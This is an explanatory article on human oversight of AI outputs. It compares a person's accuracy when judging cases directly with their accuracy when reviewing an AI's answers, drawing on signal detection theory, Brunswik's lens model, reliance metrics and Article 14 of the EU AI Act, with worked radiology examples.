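# Human oversight of AI outputs and direct human judgement: how they differ and how accurate each is

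## Judging a case and reviewing an AI's answer to it

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system in use and step in when it goes wrong. In one familiar form, the system proposes an answer, such as a diagnosis or a grade, and a person decides whether to let it stand. Checking an answer is a different task from deciding the case directly, and a person's accuracy at one may be a poor guide to their accuracy at the other. This matters because the safeguard relies on the idea that someone who could have decided the case well can also tell whether the AI has decided it well.

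Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department after a fall. A radiologist checks the CT scan of the head for fresh blood and decides whether there is an acute haemorrhage. She has the images and the referring doctor's note, but no answer from an AI. Missing a haemorrhage would delay treatment, and reporting one that isn't there could put the patient through needless procedures.

Now suppose the hospital has bought an AI tool. By the time the radiologist opens the same scan, the tool has highlighted a suspect region and estimated the probability of a haemorrhage. She looks at the region, then the rest of the scan, and signs a report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool of this kind as one of its examples. The radiologist still has to answer the same question about the patient, but now she also has to judge whether the tool's answer is right.

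In the first telling she makes a *direct judgement*, deciding the case from the evidence without seeing an AI's answer. In the second she carries out a *review*, in which she sees an AI's answer to the case and accepts, modifies or rejects it. She modifies the answer when she agrees that there is a bleed but corrects its position in the tool's draft report. She rejects it when she replaces it with her own. If the only possible answers are yes and no, she can't modify the answer, because any change gives the opposite one. If the answer is a two-page report, modifying may be most of what a reviewer does.

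### Oversight beyond the single answer

Gaube and Langer's framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science, and its twenty authors include computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, somebody has to assign the role, train the person and give them a place in the organisation. A colleague who happens to spot a mistake is not exercising oversight in this sense.

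Under the definition, oversight works if it makes harms less likely or less severe, which is not quite the same as making answers more accurate. A reviewer who corrects ten trivial errors but doesn't catch a bleed the AI missed has raised accuracy but done little for safety. Experiments on review usually count right and wrong answers, so their results are evidence about oversight only to the extent that fewer errors mean less harm.

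Gaube and colleagues separate the task from the oversight of the task. The task layer holds the job itself (finding haemorrhages), the AI tool, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer holds the people who watch all of that and can change it. Oversight can in turn run at several levels:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient.
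- Systemic oversight deals with patterns over many cases. A developer who notices that the tool's performance has drifted, and retrains it, is working at this level.
- Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand that the vendor retrain the model.

Review is a form of real-time oversight. It cannot replace the other two kinds, because some failures can't be seen in any single case. If a tool misses slightly more bleeds in older patients than in younger ones, a radiologist could review a hundred scans without noticing, while an analyst with a year of records might find the difference in an afternoon.

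*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg's list of the ways people can be involved. A person can approve each output, monitor the process with the power to intervene, or re-examine an output after the affected person contests it. An organisation can also confine the AI to supporting human decisions. The checks may cover every output or only a sample. Even an excellent reviewer who sees only one case in fifty may leave most errors in place, so the share of cases reviewed matters as well as the reviewer's skill.

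Gaube and colleagues give three levels of effective oversight, each more demanding than the one before. The lowest is handover, where the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The person is then doing something close to direct judgement, and the difficulty is knowing when to take over. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a system can register high uncertainty and still not hand over if nobody has built in a mechanism for handover.

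The middle level is error detection, in which the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. The highest is synergy, in which the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Error detection doesn't guarantee synergy, because a reviewer who catches many errors can still make the results worse by overturning even more correct answers.

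### When advice becomes review

In the radiology example, the same screen can be described as AI "advice" or as an AI output awaiting approval, though people often speak of advice as the milder of the two. In their table for the haemorrhage tool, Gaube and colleagues place the front-line radiologist who looks at the tool's flags in the task layer, as a user. They assign oversight to a senior radiologist who audits decisions and to safety officers who watch for drift. But they also treat user and overseer as roles rather than people, so a radiologist who uses the tool and overrides its mistakes holds both roles at once.

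A decision-support system leaves the final choice to a person, but according to the EDPS, the process in effect becomes automated if that person accepts the output mainly because a system produced it. Some writers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS's example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the decisions are automated and to oversee the system accordingly.

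Frequent agreement does not prove much by itself, though, because officers who follow a good tool will often agree with it, and so will officers who have stopped thinking. Telling the two apart requires looking at cases where the tool was wrong.

EU regulators take a similar approach to classifying AI systems as high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary on the European Commission's draft guidelines, stresses that there is no exemption for systems with a human in the loop, so a tool that only advises can still be high-risk.

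A person is reviewing an AI's answer if they see it and have the final say on it, whatever the organisation calls the arrangement. Approving an AI's output and taking its advice still differ in how much the person has to do. Approval needs only a click, while a person given advice may still have to write the decision, which takes at least a little thought.

### What an overseer needs

A reviewer needs more than the final say. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) identifies four conditions a person must meet to reduce risk.

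The first is causal power, meaning that the person can change the system or its effects. The requirements depend on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a broken stop button or an override that the organisation ignores by default.

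The person also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. Their knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. They need self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. An overseer can lose it if they are exhausted or if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Lastly, they need fitting intentions, which means they must want to reduce the risk. Someone who overturns good outputs out of prejudice fails this condition, however alert they are.

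Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. An organisation that names a reviewer but gives her no time to check the AI's output, or no real power to overrule it, has not made her responsible for the outcome in this sense.

Of the four conditions, epistemic access matters most for accuracy. A rested, well-meaning radiologist with full authority over the report will still sign off a wrong reading if nothing in the scan or her training reveals the error. The definition requires "sufficient" knowledge without specifying how much that is. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that different settings need different amounts. That is reasonable, but it means the four conditions can't predict how many errors a given reviewer will catch, so that has to be measured.

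They also point to a conflict that affects many reviewers of single answers, because the person overseeing the tool is often also using it to get a job done. Their example is a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the tool that ranks them. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Similarly, a radiologist with a long queue of scans is supposed to doubt the tool that helps her get through it.

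### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal demand for oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The full text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, sets out what the provider must make possible for the people who do the overseeing. They must be able to:

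- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on its output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The list covers two of the four conditions well, knowledge and power. It omits the overseer's intentions and touches on self-control only in the item on over-reliance. That item uses the psychologists' term "automation bias", the tendency to let an automated answer replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The Act applies this warning particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, so its drafters plainly did not think that keeping a person in charge of the decision removes the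 problem.

The awareness requirement is modest, however. Providers must enable overseers to know about the bias, but the article sets no figure for how many wrong outputs an overseer should catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal study of this provision, finds that the duty will be hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The organisation that deploys a tool controls much of that context, including how many cases a reviewer must clear in a day. Article 26 does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

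The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

None of this is binding yet. An amending regulation, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the application of Article 14 without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*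 (2026) counts medical devices among those products, so a haemorrhage detector would normally belong in this group. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Counting right and wrong answers

To tell whether a radiologist does better alone or as a reviewer, we need a *true answer* for each scan, meaning a fact or standard established independently of the judgement being tested. For a head scan, follow-up imaging or surgery might provide it. As an invented example, suppose a radiologist judges 1,000 scans directly, and 100 of them really show a bleed.

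| True answer | She reports a bleed | She reports no bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 90 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| No bleed | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (correct rejections) | 900 |

She is right on 945 scans, so her accuracy is 94.5%. But someone who reported "no bleed" every time, without opening a scan, would still score 90%, because only 10% of the cases have a bleed. The share of cases in which the thing sought is really there is called the *base rate*.

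Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the limits of the senses, gets round this by using two rates. The hit rate is the share of real bleeds that she reports (90 of 100, or 0.90). The false-alarm rate is the share of clear scans on which she reports a bleed (45 of 900, or 0.05). *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on sustained attention, explains that in this model each case gives the observer an amount of evidence on a single scale. Cases with a signal tend to lie higher on the scale than cases without one, but the two groups overlap. The observer sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers "present" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

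Two separate things can therefore differ between people. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how far apart the two groups of cases lie for that person, or in plain words how well she tells them apart. *Response bias*, written c, is where she puts the cut-off. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, an experiment on perception, uses the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For the radiologist, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645, which gives a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.18. A d′ of zero would mean she could not tell bleeds from clear scans. A positive c means she leans towards "no bleed", and a negative c means she leans towards "bleed". Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, researchers commonly add half a case to the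 empty cell when a rate is exactly 0 or 1.

Suppose a colleague finds 95 of the 100 bleeds but raises 90 false alarms. His d′ is also 2.93, but his c is −0.18. He is equally good at telling the scans apart but calls a bleed on weaker evidence. His accuracy is lower, at 90.5%, but a patient with a bleed would rather have him read the scan. Accuracy counts all errors equally, and neither d′ nor c measures which errors matter more.

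The same arithmetic applies to reviewing an AI's answers, except that the signal is now a wrong answer from the AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as signal detection in this way. A hit is a wrong answer that the reviewer rejects or changes, and a false alarm is a right answer that she rejects or changes. Suppose the tool is right on 950 of the 1,000 scans, and the reviewer overturns 30 of its 50 wrong answers and 40 of its 950 right ones. Her hit rate is 60%, her false-alarm rate is only about 4%, and her c is roughly 0.7, which means she leans markedly towards acceptance. Yet she ends up with 940 right answers, ten fewer than if she had accepted everything. She introduces more errors than she corrects, despite her low false-alarm rate, because the tool's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by nineteen to one.

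## What the direct judge and the reviewer each have to go on

Error counts show how often a doctor is wrong, but not whether she lacked evidence, misread it or weighed it badly. Psychologists separate these causes with the *lens model*, which grew out of Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s. The model describes a person judging a case directly, and with some additions it can also describe a reviewer.

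### Brunswik's lens

The model starts with a fact that the judge cannot observe. Suppose a doctor has found a small bleed on a head scan and needs to estimate how much it will grow by tomorrow. Tomorrow's scan will show the growth, but she has to choose a treatment tonight. She knows the bleed's current size, the patient's blood pressure, the time since his fall and whether he takes blood thinners.

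Psychologists call these signs *cues*. Each cue is imperfect, because some bleeds stop growing in patients on blood thinners, and others grow in patients with none of the warning signs. The doctor weighs the cues and writes down her judgement, say 8 millilitres. The cues act as a lens between the hidden fact and her judgement.

To describe this statistically, a researcher needs records of many patients. He uses them to fit a linear formula, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results, to predict how much the bleeds actually grew. He then fits a second formula to predict the doctor's estimates from the same cues. The first set of weights shows how strongly each cue predicts growth, and the second shows how heavily the doctor relies on it.

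The correlation between her estimates and the facts is her *achievement*. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the standard equation for it, which dates from 1964:

achievement = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

All four letters stand for correlations:

- Re is the predictability of the task, or how closely the first formula's predictions follow the facts. It does not depend on the doctor.
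- Rs is her consistency, or how closely the second formula reproduces her estimates. It falls if she gives different estimates for similar patients.
- G is matching, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if she weights the cues in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if she picks up something real that the formulas omit, such as a cue that the researcher didn't record.

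Suppose Re is 0.80, Rs is 0.85, G is 0.90 and C is 0.10. The first part of the equation is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 0.612. The second is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.527, or 0.032, so her achievement is about 0.64. If she applied the same weights with perfect consistency, Rs would be 1, the second part would be zero and her achievement would rise to 0.72. With perfect weights as well, it would reach 0.80, the limit for anyone who only adds up these cues. To exceed that, she would have to know something the formula leaves out.

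Achievement measures how closely a judge's estimates rise and fall with the true values, not the share of estimates that are right. A doctor whose every estimate was exactly 5 millilitres too high would still have an achievement of 1.

### How well people judge from cues

Karelaia and Hogarth gathered 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006, covering 259 settings and almost 320,000 judgements. Mean achievement was 0.55. A correlation of that size accounts for about 30% of the variation in the facts. The tasks were fairly predictable (0.79), and people were fairly consistent (0.80) and matched the right weights fairly well (0.81). But the equation multiplies the three together, so moderate shortfalls in each produce a large one overall. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), uses a slightly different set of 249 settings from 86 papers and describes achievement as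 fairly high on average.

People weighted cues less well when there were more than three. Matching averaged 0.71 in those settings and 0.88 in the rest. Experts were more consistent than novices once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the tasks, but their achievement was no higher.

The most important comparison for review is between people and formulas built from their own judgements. Replacing each person with a formula that uses that person's weights would have raised mean achievement from 0.55 to about 0.64, though Karelaia and Hogarth caution that a proper test needs fresh cases. The formula has no more information than the person and no better weights, so its only advantage is that it treats similar cases alike. An automated answer can therefore be worth having even if it uses only information the person could see.

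### The AI's answer as another cue

Now suppose the doctor's screen also shows an AI's estimate of 10 millilitres. In the lens model, this estimate can be treated as another cue, but one that the AI worked out partly from her other cues. If the AI included 4 millilitres because the patient takes blood thinners, and the doctor adds another 4 for the same reason, she counts the blood thinners twice. To avoid this, she needs a rough idea of what went into the AI's figure, but radiologists have been found to neglect the overlap between their evidence and the AI's.

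Karelaia and Hogarth found no benefit from overlapping cues, even though one such cue can make up for a misreading of another. Mean achievement was 0.61 where the cues were unrelated and 0.53 or 0.54 where they overlapped. Settings with overlap also tended to have more cues. After adjusting for that, overlap had no significant effect on achievement, though people still matched the right weights less well. An AI's answer may help more than an ordinary overlapping cue, because the AI may have weighed the other cues better than the person would.

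The AI's answer is also in the same units as the judgement. The doctor has to translate blood pressure into millilitres of growth, but she can copy the AI's 10 into the record. In *Taking advice, using information and knowing what you are doing*, Harries and Harvey (2000) asked people to forecast sales from four pieces of information and say how much weight they gave each. The stated weights were more appropriate when the information and the forecast were on the same scale. So people may find it easier to judge how much an AI's figure should count than how much a blood pressure reading should, although the experiment tested only the weights people reported and did not involve an AI.

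*Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms*, a study of aircraft collision detection, uses a lens model with several judges to compare a person with a set of candidate algorithms. The equation above works for any two judges of the same cues. It gives the correlation between the doctor and the AI when the AI's estimates replace the facts.

If the AI uses the doctor's cues with perfect consistency and its weights match the right ones at 0.95, its achievement is 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76. If its weights also match the doctor's at 0.95, her estimates correlate with the AI's at 0.95 × 0.85, or 0.81. Her estimates correlate more strongly with the AI's than either set does with the facts, because both miss what the cues don't reveal. An AI answer close to a reviewer's own is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right than she might think.

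### Judging the AI as well as the patient

The reviewer also has to decide how far to trust the AI. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, treat this as a separate lens problem. The reviewer can't directly observe how trustworthy the system is for a given task and context, so she has to infer it from cues, such as her own experience with the system or a certification label. In their theory, she will judge accurately only if relevant cues are available and she notices them and uses them well. For example, a "92% confident" label beside an estimate helps only if the tool is right more often when it shows a high figure.

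Knowing how accurate the AI is overall isn't enough to decide what to do with a particular answer. If the doctor knows it is right 95 times in 100, she can accept its answers readily, but she doesn't know which five to reject. In signal detection terms, the AI's record can help her set a sensible response bias, but to improve her sensitivity she needs cues that differ between its right and wrong answers.

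Sometimes the answer itself is such a cue. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used a version of the lens model to compare how language models and organisations weigh the same evidence. One test used 600 past credit cases, half rated good risks and half bad. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the past ratings 48.3% of the time and DeepSeek-v3.2 52.5%, both close to chance. But GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% of the applicants good risks, and DeepSeek-v3.2 only 5.5%. These figures imply that DeepSeek-v3.2's "good" ratings matched the record about 73% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini's only about half the time. A reviewer who knew only the overall scores would have no reason to trust one model's "good" ratings more than the other's.

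In *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, Ellen Bass and Amy Pritchett (2002) developed a method that covers both of the reviewer's problems. They asked people to predict conflicts between aircraft in a simplified air traffic task, then measured how far each person's judgements differed from the automated judge's, how far the person compromised, and how well the person understood the automated judge. Participants tended to compromise with it over time. Men did better than women at first, but this difference disappeared once participants saw the automated judge's output, so their scores no longer showed who had been better without it.

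There was also a trend for the better judges to predict the automated judge more accurately, though they overestimated how close their own judgements were to its judgements. In a later report on the method, *Human-Automated Judge Learning* (2008), Bass and Pritchett again found that better judges were better at predicting the automated judge. This counts against treating direct judgement and review as unrelated skills. But someone could be excellent at predicting an automated judge's answers and still miss most of its errors.

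The 2008 experiment also varied whether the display gave information about the automation's judgement strategy, and this affected both conflict and compromise. *Trust automation and feedback*, a chapter that also builds on the lens model, suggests telling people in advance about an aid's judgement policy and performance. Karelaia and Hogarth's results make this plausible, since they found that people improved most when researchers told them how the cues related to the facts. They found no evidence that learning the outcome of each judgement helped, so a reviewer who hears only that the AI was wrong in a particular case may learn slowly.

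### How much of the evidence the reviewer can see

What the reviewer is judging depends on how her evidence compares with the AI's. Suppose first that the doctor sees everything the AI used. She can estimate the growth of the bleed herself and compare her estimate with the AI's, so she is still judging the patient. The AI's answers add no new facts, but they may be more consistent than hers, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. However, if the AI responds to a texture in the scan that is too faint for a human to see, the doctor effectively has less evidence than the AI, even though both have the same scan.

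She may instead know more than the AI. Perhaps the patient has told her that he stopped taking blood thinners last month, while the AI worked from an old medication list. She is again judging the patient, and she has a good reason to change the answer, however reliable the AI usually is. In the lens equation, this kind of knowledge shows up in C. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.13 when people had to find or infer the cues themselves and 0.03 when researchers gave them the cues. They take this as a sign that people were using information missing from the researchers' formulas. It is hard for the doctor to know how much to change the answer, because she should subtract whatever the AI added for the blood thinners and may not know how much that was.

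The reviewer is in a worse position if the AI has evidence she lacks, such as five years of the patient's records that she has no time to read. She can check the AI's estimate against the scan, but she has to judge its use of the records by her opinion of the AI. When its estimate is much higher than hers, it may have found something in the records or it may be wrong, and she can't tell which from the scan. If she overrides it whenever they disagree, she discards its estimates in the cases where the extra evidence made a difference.

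In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), showing people more of how an AI reached its answer made them follow it more often but did not make them any better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. The AI combined several types of data and was right on 75% of trials. Some participants got only its overall advice, while others also got separate advice for each type of data, an explanation in ordinary language, or both. The share of trials on which people either followed right advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with both additions, still below the 75% they would have scored by following the AI every time.

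Finally, the doctor may have only the AI's output, "10 millilitres", with no scan or notes. She can then judge only whether 10 is a plausible figure and whether the AI is usually right. She can still use her general knowledge of how much bleeds grow, but she knows nothing about this patient.

The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* describes how a sensible person would weigh advice by its plausibility. They would give plausible advice roughly the same weight whether or not the adviser sometimes misleads, but would trust implausible advice only if the adviser is very unlikely to mislead. A reviewer who follows this rule will catch absurd answers and pass ordinary-looking ones. If the AI makes 50 errors and only 10 fall outside the normal range, she can't pick out the other 40. She may also reject a correct answer about the rare patient whose bleed is about to grow enormously.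 People who review long drafts or code can have much the same problem, even when they can see the whole output.

### Is review a different kind of judgement?

One argument that it is starts from the question the person has to answer. The direct judge asks how much the bleed will grow, while the reviewer asks whether the AI's figure is right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the second question explicit in a model of advice-taking. For a yes-or-no decision, let p be the person's unaided accuracy and q the AI-alone accuracy. Let h be the chance that she takes the AI's advice when it is right and she is wrong, and f the chance that she takes it when it is wrong and she is right. Then:

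final accuracy = p·q + p·(1 − q)·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·q·h

The first term covers cases where both are right, the second those where she rightly keeps her own answer, and the third those where she rightly switches to the AI's. Suppose that p and q are both 0.80. A doctor with an h of 0.6 and an f of 0.3 ends up right in about 85% of cases. A colleague who is equally good at direct judgement, but has an h of 0.3 and an f of 0.6, ends up right in about 75%. The exact figures assume that the person and the AI err independently, which is unlikely if they share evidence.

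None of this requires a new kind of judgement, however. A doctor who treats the AI's answer as one more cue will tend to switch to it when the scan is ambiguous and keep her own answer when the scan is clear, and this alone will produce some value of h and of f. She also has to judge the reliability of her other cues, since a blood pressure reading can come from a badly fitted cuff. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar but broader view. It treats an AI interface as a collection of cues that shape a person's reasoning in various ways, and a recommendation to accept or ignore is only one of them.

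The reply doesn't fully explain how people weigh estimates, because their role also matters. In an experiment reported in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they got identical feedback on the accuracy of past judgements. This could reflect a general reluctance to change one's mind rather than something specific to advice. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) point to many studies in which people gave too little weight to new evidence against their earlier beliefs. Either way, a reviewer who has already formed an opinion is likely to treat the AI's answer differently from one who has not.

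The most direct test comes from air traffic control. Loft and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, had people decide whether aircraft were in conflict, either alone or with an aid that was right 75% or 95% of the time. They fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for each response until there is enough to choose one. With the 95% aid, people counted its advice directly as evidence, much as the one-more-cue account predicts. With the 75% aid, they mostly did not, and used it as an adviser instead. When people gave the right response despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matched decisions without an aid.

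*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* modelled 24 people making 2,400 such decisions each, and gave a role to inhibition, the holding back of a response. Inhibition is more like a check on the person's own judgement than an extra piece of evidence. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that people were more cautious about advice from an algorithm, but gathered evidence at the same rate whatever the source of the advice.

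Together, these results favour the one-more-cue account for a reviewer who can see the evidence and has good reason to trust the tool. The account fits less well when the tool is often wrong, and it fails when she sees only the AI's answer, because she then has no other evidence about the case to combine it with.

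## How accuracy is scored in each task, and when the scores can be compared

A radiologist who judges scans directly is scored mainly on her unaided accuracy. One who reviews an AI tool's output can be scored in two ways. Final accuracy compares the report she signs with the true answer about the patient, so it is the natural score to compare with unaided accuracy. The other kind of score, used in the signal detection approach of Langer and colleagues, measures how well she distinguished the tool's wrong answers from its right ones.

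A reviewer can have high final accuracy and a low error-detection rate. If a tool is right on 99 scans in 100, a radiologist who approves every answer without reading it has a final accuracy of 99% and an error-detection rate of zero.

The symbol d′ can also cause confusion because it can describe either task. The invented radiologist who judged 1,000 scans directly had a d′ of 2.93, while the invented reviewer who ended up with ten fewer right answers than the tool had a d′ of 1.98 for telling the tool's wrong answers from its right ones. The lower d′ doesn't show that reviewing is harder, because the radiologist's d′ covers every scan, including many that any radiologist would get right. The reviewer's d′ depends on how clearly the tool's mistakes stand out, and a good tool may make most of its mistakes on scans that anyone would find hard.

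### Which response counts as a hit

Papers on review define a hit differently. Langer and colleagues use the word for rejecting a wrong AI answer, as does *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models rather than people as overseers. In *Beyond AI advice*, a hit is instead following correct advice, and a false alarm is following wrong advice.

Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Under the error-finding convention, her hit rate is 0.60 and her false-alarm rate is 0.10. Under the advice-taking convention, the rates are 0.90 and 0.40. Her d′ is 1.53 either way, but her c changes from 0.51 to −0.51. A positive c therefore means that a reviewer leans towards acceptance in papers that use the first convention, and towards rejection in papers that use the second.

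The scores also differ, less visibly, in which cases they count. *Beyond AI advice* calculates its rates only from cases where the person's first judgement differed from the AI's. Pooled over ten datasets, people who were right at first kept their answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed. But the AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, and these disagreements made up only about 13%. In the rest of the AI's errors, the person had made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted a second look. If people never abandon an answer that matches the AI's, as the paper's model assumes, they rejected only about 45% of all its wrong answers. On the same assumption, they rejected only about 18% of all its right answers, compared with 66% of the right answers they had first disagreed with.

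### Measures of reliance

Much of the research on human review of AI outputs measures reliance, meaning the way people's decisions follow or depart from the AI's answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 studies that tried to measure whether people relied on AI when they should. Of these, 16 reported final accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Under-reliance, agreement and switching were each reported in 8 studies.

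*Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, lists the formulas for many of these measures and the weaknesses of most. The table below draws on both papers.

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Right final decisions ÷ all decisions | Whether the reviewer caught errors or the AI simply made few |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions matching the AI ÷ all decisions | What the person would have decided anyway, and whether it was right |
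| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement | Whether switching helped |
| Weight of advice | Distance moved from the first answer ÷ distance from the first answer to the advice | Whether the move brought the answer closer to the truth |
| Over-reliance | Wrong AI answers accepted ÷ wrong AI answers | How many right answers the person rejected |
| Under-reliance | Right AI answers rejected ÷ right AI answers | How many wrong answers the person accepted |
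| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | All cases where the person and the AI first agreed |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | The same cases of first agreement |

Campagner and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians on MRI scans, X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopies. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the clinicians would have reached some of the same answers without it. To isolate the AI's influence, the researchers measured how well the clinicians' first judgements and final decisions each agreed with the AI, then subtracted the first score from the second. The difference was largest for X-rays, at 0.27.

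The two "relative" measures take account of first judgements, but a reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the AI can score too high on them. For example, an AI might be wrong on 100 scans, and a radiologist might independently make the same mistake on 90 of them. If she is right on the other ten and keeps her answers, her relative self-reliance is 100%, even though 90 of the 100 errors reach patients' records.

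Researchers also use the same words for different behaviour. Raees and Papangelis identify three ways in which studies classify reliance. Under two of them, a doctor who starts with a wrong diagnosis and then adopts the AI's correct one has relied on the AI appropriately or correctly. Under the third, which is based on how far technology dominates its users, the same act is "beneficial over-reliance". One paper's count of over-reliance may therefore include cases that would be counted as successes in another.

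Even a well-defined acceptance rate is a poor measure of the quality of the decisions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no cases and a reviewer who accepts seven of its answers. All ten final decisions are right if she overrides the three wrong answers, but only four are if she overrides three right ones. Overriding three answers at random would give an average of 5.8 right decisions.

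Measures that add up good acceptances and good rejections have the opposite weakness, because they can rise when people accept more advice of any quality. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI was right 75% of the time, so if an explanation makes people follow it four percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong, the score gains three points from right answers and loses one from wrong ones.

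Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definitions of relying on AI too much or too little can lead to contradictory diagnoses. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have used it too little. But when researchers examine the cases these people got wrong, they often find that most of the errors came from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which counts as using it too much.

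Guo and colleagues compare the reviewer with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's first answer and the AI's. Part of the reviewer's shortfall from this ideal, or loss, comes from following the AI too often or too seldom when the two answers differ. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. They applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with questions from the American law school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal, but this accounted for little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not remove most of the loss.

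Campagner and colleagues object that Guo's measure of reliance ignores the rejection of wrong answers. The objection is fair if a study reports only how often people followed the AI, but Guo's discrimination loss does include failures to reject wrong answers. Separating reliance from discrimination resembles separating response bias from sensitivity, and final accuracy alone can't show which of the two needs to improve.

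### Converting between the scores in yes-or-no tasks

When there are only two possible answers, anything that differs from a wrong answer must be right. Schoeffer and colleagues use this to show that final accuracy exceeds AI-alone accuracy only if the reviewer overrides more wrong answers than right ones. In terms of rates, let q be the AI-alone accuracy, e the error-detection rate and r the false-rejection rate. Then:

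final accuracy = q·(1 − r) + (1 − q)·e

Suppose a radiologist judges every scan without looking at the AI's answer, then rejects every AI answer that differs from hers. On scans where the AI is wrong, she rejects its answer exactly when she is right, so e equals her accuracy on those scans. On scans where the AI is right, she rejects its answer exactly when she is wrong, so r is one minus her accuracy on those scans. The formula then gives a final accuracy equal to her unaided accuracy, because her review only reproduces her direct judgement.

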